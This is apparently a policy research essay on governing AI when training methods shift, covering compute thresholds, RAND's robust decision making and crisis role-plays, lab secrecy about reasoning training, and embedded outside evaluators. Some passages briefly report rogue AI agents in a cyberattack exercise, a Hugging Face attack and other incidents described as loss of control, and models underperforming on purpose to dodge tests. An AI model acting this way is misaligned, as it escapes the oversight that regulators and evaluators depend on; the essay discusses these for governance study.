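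*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes many specialist systems in place of one generalist model. This would cause two problems for the EU's rules. Thirty specialists trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP each would use 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but each would fall far below the 10²⁵ threshold. Some might also not count as general-purpose models, since the Commission already excludes models that only transcribe speech.

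### Whether language models will stall

RAND doubted that ever larger language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. According to AEI's summary, RAND's reasons were that the models' wrong answers sound confident, that the models falter when a simple problem is reworded, that good training text is finite, and that energy is becoming too expensive. TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough* reports a poll of 475 AI researchers, three-quarters of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

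Language models have kept improving since. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose from about 8% for o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Sarma and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues list more recent achievements, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check, and draft patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Both claims come from OpenAI's own publications and may be overstated, but even allowing for that, a proposal from early 2025 that assumed language models would soon stall would now look doubtful.

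Alternative routes to advanced AI are still worth testing. Sarma and colleagues distinguish whether scaling will keep bringing gains from whether those gains will be enough for AGI, and progress since 2025 bears mostly on the first question. The compute premise also weakened even though the models were still language models.

The history of AI gives reasons to expect both continued scaling and a change of paradigm. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recalls AI researcher Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods with a lot of computing power usually beat attempts to imitate human thinking. But the Computing Research Association's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) points out that people hailed each earlier paradigm as a new age of AI, and later paradigms superseded it while building on its insights. The next change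 may therefore be a hybrid, and a law that defines its subject as "large language models" could go out of date without anyone noticing a clear break. Exercises should test other futures as well as continued progress with language models, though that is probably the most important one.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method used by RAND's researchers, is a more systematic way to test a plan against many futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps. First, the people responsible for the decision define their goals, options and uncertainties. Second, analysts run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without first agreeing which is most likely. Third, they look for what the plan's failures have in common. Fourth, everyone considers whether preventing those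 failures is worth the cost, and the cycle starts again with a revised plan.

Their main example is a Californian water agency whose 2005 plan ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, counting it as a failure if the total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. Three of six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only when they occurred together: less rain, less of it reaching underground stores, and larger climate effects on imported water than expected. The agency could cut the failures to about 30 without changing its immediate actions if it checked supply against demand every five years and corrected the plan when the gap grew too large.

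A second example shows how much can depend on one unexamined premise. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the size of these payments was one of only two that mattered much. The guarantee saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about the payments.

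The same steps can be applied to a compute threshold. As an illustration, suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. After *y* years it takes

10²⁶ / (*a*^*y* × *b*) FLOP

where *a* is the yearly gain in efficiency and *b* is the gain from outside the training run, such as better tools. A rule fails if this number is below its threshold. Let *a* be 2, 3 or 6, *y* be 1, 2 or 3, and *b* be 1, 3 or 10. This gives 27 combinations.

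| Rule (illustration) | Combinations in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | 19 of 27 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, lowered each year by the measured efficiency gain | 12 of 27 |
| Fixed threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 of 27 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, lowered each year by the measured efficiency gain | 0 of 27 |

Rules that change yearly are tested just before their next change, when they are one year behind. If the regulator updates the 10²⁵ threshold every year, 12 failures remain, all involving gains from outside the training run. Better reviews of the threshold would not prevent these failures, so the regulator needs a second measure.

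### Three measures in four futures

Few technical futures can be written as a formula, but an analyst can do a rougher version of the test in words. The table below is also an illustration, and a specialist might dispute the judgements in it.

| Measure | Training over many sites | Hundredfold efficiency gain | Gains from outside the model | Specialist systems replace language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
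| Compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Weakened: no single cloud company sees the total | Fails: what took 10²⁵ FLOP now takes 10²³ | Fails: tools and private data add nothing to the total | Fails: each system can stay below the threshold |
| Capability tests before release | Weakened: a hidden developer won't submit its model | Weakened: far more models need testing | Weakened: testers can't reproduce every user's tools and data | Weakened: each speciality needs its own tests |
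| Duties on companies that spend heavily on AI research | Fails: a loose network has no responsible company | Weakened: a small company can build a dangerous model | Weakened: outside firms that build on the model may escape | Works: the duties apply whatever the company builds |

Capability tests have the fewest outright failures, with none, but they are weakened in all four columns, mostly because they need more staff and knowledge than regulators have. A government that couldn't hire enough testers should count several of those entries as failures. Company duties have drawbacks that the table leaves out. Goemans and colleagues warn that strict versions, such as licensing, may favour established companies, and that the duties can turn into box-ticking.

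The table is more useful for choosing a combination of measures than for choosing a single best one. Adding company duties to a compute threshold helps in three of the futures but does little about training spread over many sites, because both measures then depend on someone being able to see the whole project. Tests still cover models trained this way if their makers release them openly. If today's methods continue, the threshold is the cheapest of the three measures, so it is worth keeping alongside others that depend on different premises.

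### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has also used role-play to explore how officials might respond to sudden advances. In its Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior American officials in a crisis and recommend a course of action to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first received intelligence that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI. Participants had to judge whether such technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to do this quickly. Their advice depended heavily on how they defined AGI and whether they thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. Participants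 who expected a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

In a second *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Participants chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI agent or someone else. Many thought existing capabilities would be insufficient. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a response plan written before the crisis.

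Role-play is good at showing which technical claims participants' advice depends on, because participants who change their minds about such a claim may also change their advice. It can also expose unstated premises. Participants in Two Moonshots often proposed more investment and looser energy regulation, which makes most sense if progress depends on computing power. They also suggested giving AI companies sensitive or even classified data, which could produce the asset gain that Goemans and colleagues describe, a gain that no compute threshold would measure.

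A role-play can't show whether a premise is true, because the people who write the scenario decide what is technically possible. Six groups debating how to respond to a 12-month timetable provide no evidence that anyone could meet it. Robot Insurgency came to look less far-fetched because of an event outside the exercise, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, nine months after RAND published its report.

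Organisers could learn more by varying the technical facts. They might tell half the groups that China's programme relies on one enormous data centre, and the other half that it relies on a new architecture that needs few chips. If both halves recommended tighter chip export controls, the participants would probably not have noticed what those controls depend on. Separating the effect of the facts from differences between groups would take more than six runs.

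### Choosing the futures

Researchers don't need to test every future somebody might imagine, because a proposal depends on only a few premises, and two futures that break the same premise in the same way can share a column. RAND's older test for vulnerable assumptions also excludes any future that couldn't plausibly arrive in time. In the insurance example, the method narrowed 17 uncertain factors to two. But it can only find factors that somebody has already listed, so it offers no protection against a route that nobody has thought of.

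A more serious problem is that authors can choose futures in which their own proposal does well. No accepted standard prevents this. A literature review cited by CFG, a European think tank, found that foresight for technology governance still lacks standardised frameworks. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of scenarios can look arbitrary or biased. Running every combination is partly meant to solve this, but authors still choose the range of values to combine. If the example above had left out the tenfold gain from outside the training run, the yearly updated threshold of 10²⁵ would have failed in only 3 of 18 combinations instead of 12 of 27.

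It would be better to let a critic of the proposal choose some of the futures, and to require the author to name at least one in which the proposal fails. The author should also attach a signpost to each future. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signposts for planners who expect slow progress: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either one, they suggest, should lead those planners to revise their assumptions.

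Robust rules can also be impractical. The only rule in the example that never failed started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell every year. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the threshold would be about 2.8 × 10²² by the third year, which is below the Commission's 10²³ mark for general-purpose models and far too low to work as a filter. The water agency faced a similar choice. The plan that would have removed almost all the failures was the hardest to carry out, so the agency accepted about 25 failures in 200 for a more manageable one.

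Some strategies are more robust because their goals are more limited. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, partly by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Their strategy depends less on technical premises because it doesn't aim to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down, but it would disappoint anyone who thinks safety requires one or the other.

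### Making policy before the technology settles

In *A Moving Target*, Anton Leicht doubts that anyone knows enough yet to write comprehensive AI regulation. He wrote the essay just after the US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. He was glad the moratorium failed but thought the debate had neglected the question of when it is too early to regulate.

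One of Leicht's main examples is the EU's AI Act. Its drafters first targeted deployed systems and added rules for general-purpose models late in the process. Inference scaling soon made the compute thresholds a poor fit. Leicht argues that no indicator reliably warns of such changes. The same chips suit many methods, so nobody could have foreseen reasoning models by watching who bought the chips. Effects on jobs and growth are easier to observe but may come too late.

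One response is to write rules that don't depend on the technical paradigm, such as whistleblower protections, reporting duties and outside evaluations. Leicht supports these but thinks they are too small for the problem, and that politicians have little reason to champion a minor remedy for what they call an enormous danger. Such rules also depend on the technology more than they seem to. California's SB 53, for example, is largely a transparency law but uses a compute threshold to define which developers it covers.

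Another response is a conditional rule, which legislators pass now but which takes effect only when some measurement crosses a threshold. Leicht thinks the measurements aren't good enough. A vague condition leaves companies unsure whether the rule applies, and a precise one gives them a reason to train for the test or to underperform on purpose. Legislators would also get little credit for a law that might do nothing for years.

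The water agency's check every five years was also a conditional rule, and it worked well in RAND's model. But the agency was tracking its own supply and demand and had no reason to falsify the figures, whereas an AI regulator depends partly on figures from the companies it regulates. This difference supports Leicht's doubts about triggers that automatically impose heavy duties. It matters less for a trigger that only starts a review, because a company gains less by avoiding a review.

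Leicht concludes that researchers need either reliable criteria for recognising a lasting paradigm or conditional rules that politicians want to pass. In the meantime, he would pursue transparency, government capacity and resilience. His first requirement may be too strict. The water agency only had to know which combination of changes would make its plan fail and how it would notice them, not which climate it would get. Regulators can do the same for a compute threshold without knowing how developers will build AI in 2030, as long as they can still find out how developers build it now.

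## Delay caused by laboratories' secrecy about training methods

Outsiders can learn how AI is built only if developers let it become known, and the leading laboratories publish much less about their training methods than they once did. The disclosure lag is the time between a laboratory's first use of a method and when outsiders can analyse it. Researchers then add their own delay, which is the time they take to notice the method and work out what it means for policy. Disclosure rules can shorten the disclosure lag, while registers, signposts and advisers mostly shorten the researchers' delay, so knowing which was longer helps in choosing a remedy.

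### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning training is a good case to measure, because it weakened the compute premise and most of its dates are public.

| Date | Event | Days since previous event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2023 | Reuters reports on Q*, an OpenAI project | – | Unnamed sources |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and hides its reasoning | 294 | Public release |
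| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and explains how it trained it | 130 | Published paper |
| January–February 2025 | Caputo and Ord publish early governance analyses | At most 39 | Published essays |

The 2023 date has the weakest support. RNZ's *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023) carries a Reuters story in which two unnamed people said that OpenAI researchers had written to the board warning of a powerful discovery shortly before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters had not seen the letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* reports that a source told The Verge the board never received one.

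There is better evidence for the project than for the letter. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email after Reuters asked about it, and some staff thought the project might be a breakthrough. Q* could reportedly do well on basic mathematics tests. These reports didn't explain how OpenAI had trained it.

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the training data or the amount of compute, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. The full version of o1 followed in December. The claim that Q* led to o1 comes from press reports.

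DeepSeek's paper gave enough detail for others to try the method. During training, R1-Zero wrote a group of answers to each question, and simple programs checked whether each answer was correct and in the right format. If answer *i* scored *r*ᵢ, its weight in training was

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two of eight answers were correct and scored 1, and the other six scored 0. Each correct answer would get a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training would make the model more likely to write answers like the correct two. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand worked examples. Once the method was published, outsiders could estimate the compute used for reasoning training instead of guessing from a company's hints.

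### Separating secrecy from slow research

If Q* used the method behind o1, at least 424 days (about 14 months) passed between OpenAI's first use of it and DeepSeek's paper. If the press was wrong to connect Q* with o1, the lag was the 130 days between o1's release and the paper, plus however long OpenAI had been training o1 before its release.

The delay arguably hasn't ended for o1 itself. DeepSeek's paper describes DeepSeek's own methods, and OpenAI may have used different ones. Epoch AI still calls its figures for o1's base model and training compute best guesses.

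The researchers' own delay depends on which facts they needed. Ord and Caputo asked how governance would change if developers relied more on inference than on pre-training. They could ask this once o1-preview was released in September 2024, without waiting for DeepSeek. Measured from that release, their delay was about four to five months, and secrecy explains little of it.

Leicht's *The Politics of Inference Scaling* shows how much an analyst could infer without knowing the training method. The essay is undated, but he wrote it after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and before its release, and it doesn't mention DeepSeek. He used the $200 monthly subscription for o1's most expensive version and o3's reported scores to work out that the best AI would become expensive to use. He expected this to cause political disputes over unequal access, and thought countries without large data centres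 would be unable to run the best models even if they could obtain them.

Secrecy made him less certain. He suspected that o1 might be built on the small GPT-4o-mini and o3 on the larger GPT-4o, or even on an unreleased GPT-5. In that case, part of o3's improvement would have come from a better base model, and the evidence against the compute premise would have been weaker than it seemed. He also urged caution about the o3 announcement because outsiders had verified so little of it.

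A register could have cut the researchers' delay. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson published estimates of how far inference can replace training. A reader could then have recorded a signpost in the register, such as "a leading developer sells a model whose scores rise substantially with compute at run time". That condition would have been met on the day OpenAI released o1-preview.

Acting on the Q* reports would have been much riskier. The reports described a model that could do simple mathematics, but they contained nothing about compute, so anyone who abandoned the compute premise in November 2023 would have been right mostly by luck. A register could mark such a leak "reported" and list it as a reason to look for more evidence, but the leak shouldn't lower the confidence figure much.

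### Newer methods that outsiders cannot analyse

OpenAI's result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad suggests another advance in training, but outsiders know less about it than about R1. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's researchers credited a "universal verifier" along with reward models. A verifier is a model that judges whether another model's answer is correct. DeepSeek's simple programs could check a final number against an answer key, but they couldn't check an Olympiad solution this way because it is a proof. A verifier that judges proofs well could extend reinforcement learning to many tasks that don't have a single correct answer.

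There seems to be no public account of how OpenAI trained the verifier, how much compute it used, or whether later products depend on it. Policymakers can mostly ignore the verifier if it works only for mathematics, but if it also works for legal or biological reasoning, premises about which tasks AI will learn last may already be out of date.

In 2026, the gap between internal use and public release also became important. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, covers models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Without METR's access to Anthropic's private data, the public might have learned this later or not at all.

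OpenAI also has models that outsiders can't use. On 22 November, its chief scientist published the company's internal pre-training measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and thezvi notes that the graph shows an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. Some finished models reach only selected customers. In November, OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). This may stop criminals from using the model, but it also excludes most of the researchers who would test it.

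Pachocki's graph is the most useful disclosure of 2026 for checking the compute premise, but OpenAI published it almost a year after GPT-5.2, the last model before pre-training began to improve again. The graph shows log-perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. An internal model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, GPT-4's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the internal model's to a choice between about 2.1.

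Outsiders can't recalculate OpenAI's pretraining scores. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code, and that other laboratories' figures are not available. OpenAI attributes the rapid improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automated research. Readers can't check this split, although it affects how soon a compute threshold needs its next review.

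### What laboratories withhold

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 was an early example of this secrecy. It gave many test results but, citing competition and safety, omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. Governance researchers who wanted to know whether GPT-4 exceeded a compute threshold therefore had to rely on outside estimates from the start.

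Google DeepMind had long published more openly, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025, based on interviews with current and former staff, that the company had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and making researchers convince more colleagues before publishing. If so, a new paper may describe a method that Google's products have already used for half a year or more. Researchers who date a technical change by its first publication will then date it too late.

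The broadest measure of secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their main models. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in the third and latest edition, in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

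The fall of 18 points exaggerates how much companies changed, because the 2025 edition added new criteria and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. As a hypothetical example, if ten companies fell from 58 to 46 and three newcomers scored 20 each, the average would be 40, although the ten had lost only 12 points. Some of the fall is probably real, however. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's separate AI Index, lists data sources and computing resources among the areas with lower scores and reports that developers release most models without their training code.

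Laboratories that release a model's weights often still withhold information about its training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data required by a standard definition of open-source AI. Exame likewise reports that DeepSeek and Meta scored low in the transparency index although they release open models. DeepSeek was unusually forthcoming about R1's method but did not publish the training data.

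### The reasons laboratories give

Laboratories have real reasons for secrecy, some better than others. When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, it cited competitive advantage, user experience, and its wish to monitor the model's unedited thoughts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that malicious actors could use some of what the company keeps private, and that other information is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A developer may also worry that publishing its methods will help reckless competitors build dangerous models.

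The concern about misuse is strongest for complete recipes. After DeepSeek published its method, any well-funded developer could train a reasoning model, including developers that took few precautions. The concern is much weaker for the figures that governance researchers need most, such as the share of a model's training compute used for reasoning training. Knowing whether that share was 10% or 60% would hardly help anyone build a weapon. It might help a competitor plan its next model, which is presumably why Anthropic uses compute as its example of commercially sensitive information.

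The commercial harm from disclosure also seems bearable in some cases. Pachocki admits that his figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and OpenAI published them anyway because it wanted shared safety limits. But this is only one case, and the disclosure served a policy OpenAI was promoting. A company would be less willing to publish figures that made its models look weaker or more dangerous.

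### Inferring methods from outside signs

While a method stays secret, outsiders can look for its effects. One of the first clues about o1 was that OpenAI charged six times as much per token for o1-preview as for the newest version of GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was built on GPT-4o, although the price could easily have suggested a much larger model. Prices depend on the company's profit margin and the efficiency of its software as well as on model size. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% and said that the model was unchanged.

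Token use was more informative. OpenAI billed customers for o1's hidden reasoning tokens, so customers could see how many the model had used. If a new model uses ten times as many tokens for the same questions, its developer has probably turned to inference scaling. But a low count doesn't rule that out, because a developer can train a model to reason more briefly, or run several attempts at once and bill for only one.

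Speed puts a limit on a model's size. To write one token, the chips normally have to read every parameter in use from memory. An Nvidia H100 can read about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. If eight of them write 100 tokens per second for one user, and each parameter takes up one byte, the model uses at most

8 × 3.35 × 10¹² / 100 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ parameters

for each token. Outsiders rarely know the number or type of chips, though, and developers have ways to raise the speed. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, the limit triples to about 800 billion parameters. Even the right number would not give the training compute, which also depends on how much data the developer used and on any reasoning training.

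Some analysts guess whether two models share a pre-trained base by comparing how well they recall obscure facts. A drop in recall may mean that the developer switched to a new base, or only that later training damaged the model's memory.

Outsiders can monitor data centres to estimate how much a company could train, but they learn little about how it trains. As Leicht argues, public data on the allocation of compute would not have revealed the shift to reasoning models, partly because owners can divide a cluster and rent out the parts. The case of o1 supports this argument, since its extra training probably took less compute than the margin of error in even Epoch AI's most confident estimates. Even measuring the electricity use of every data centre in the country would not have revealed such a small change.

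Job advertisements can reveal a change in training methods before laboratories disclose it. A laboratory that advertises for mathematicians to write problems and grade solutions is probably preparing for reinforcement learning. But laboratories also recruit for experiments that fail, and they can buy such work from contractors without advertising it. An advertisement therefore justifies asking an adviser whether a premise is outdated, but it is weak evidence for rejecting the premise.

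Open replications provide the most detail. When an open model matches a closed one, outsiders can see at least one way to achieve the result and work out roughly what it requires. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, close to the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1. A governance researcher could plan on a similar wait before studying a new capability in an open model.

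This inference can be wrong because the open developer may have used a different method or trained on a closed model's answers. Training on those answers is much cheaper than discovering the capability independently, so the replication would make the original training look cheaper than it was. The 4.4-month lag is also counted from the closed model's first public appearance. If the laboratory used the model privately for half a year before that, the full lag is more than ten months.

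These signs are more convincing together. In September 2024, the high price, the hidden tokens and OpenAI's own graph all suggested inference scaling, though none would have been convincing alone. Even together, they could not have shown how much compute the reasoning training used.

### Legal duties to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers their training methods, the main design choices and the compute they used. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation but must protect trade secrets. Providers must also give some information to companies that build on their models. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training, which does not cover training methods.

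Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the documentation of GPT-4o and o1 may not be due until nearly three years after o1-preview appeared. For newer models, the AI Office can already demand documentation and fine a company that refuses. It doesn't have to announce these requests, so outsiders can't tell how often it makes them.

The AI Office could still publish some of what it knows without revealing any one company's figures. For example, it could report each year what share of training compute the providers of the largest models spent after pre-training, as a range across all of them. Researchers could compare this range with the signpost for Heim and Koessler's claim about post-training. With only a few providers, the range would have to be wide to keep competitors from working out which company was at each end.

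California's SB 53, by contrast, makes more information public but requires little disclosure about training. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. Neither document has to describe the training method or compute. Developers must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. This covers the period before release better than most rules do, but the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

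SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. An employee who works on catastrophic risks can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. SB 53 offers little protection to an engineer who wants to tell governance researchers that a common belief about training is out of date, since that information may reveal no danger or breach even if it is important for policy.

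Employees may also fear retaliation. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. An evaluator would often learn from such informal conversations that a method had changed.

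Lawsuits occasionally reveal facts that laboratories have no duty to disclose. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, lawsuits take years, and the facts they reveal are those that help prove the case.

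### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Companies used to let them test a model shortly before its release, when employees might already have used it for months. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development.

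More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and disclose their access and its terms. Anthropic and OpenAI were initially further from this position than their pledges suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish and worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions accurately, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

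Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October, it announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and that they could publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

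METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. This arrangement conflicts with the open letter's condition about other business.

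METR probably conducted its reviews so far under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. METR's 11-week assessment of research acceleration, published on 5 November, must also have started before the October announcement. Even so, the assessment's finding about Anthropic's training compute is the best example yet of an outside evaluator giving the public information about the compute premise that the public could not have learned otherwise.

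OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ among the four participating organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

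METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It will be able to sample versions of the model saved during training and records of the model's attempts at tasks. This assessment comes closest of the four to covering the methods that governance researchers need to understand. But METR is looking for misbehaviour, and the description does not require it to report how much compute the run used.

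Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, due to start in early December. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it finds.

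Critics think OpenAI has broken its promise. An NPR report, reposted as Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), quotes a safety researcher who objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the evaluators' staff and chooses which employees they can interview. Mother Jones has an interest in the matter because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI answers that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to give evaluators more access over time.

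Time may limit evaluators as much as access does. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. Evaluators this short of time are unlikely to also check whether the premises of a three-year-old policy still hold.

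| Route | What it can show about training | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act technical documentation | Methods, design choices and compute | EU and national officials, on request |
| AI Act training summary | Broad content of the training data | The public |
| SB 53 transparency reports | Risks of released models, not methods | The public, with redactions |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | Risks of models not yet released | State officials |
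| SB 53 whistleblowing | Dangers and breaches of the law | Officials or managers |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | The public, with limited redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | The public for released models, a board committee for the rest |

Evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research could help governance researchers more by answering a few fixed questions after every assessment, such as whether reasoning training now takes more compute than pre-training, and whether any model that scored near the top in the company's internal tests used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A yes or no would be enough to trigger a review of the register entry and would reveal far less than the compute figures that Anthropic wants to protect. The programmes are voluntary, though, so a company could drop the questions when an answer became inconvenient.
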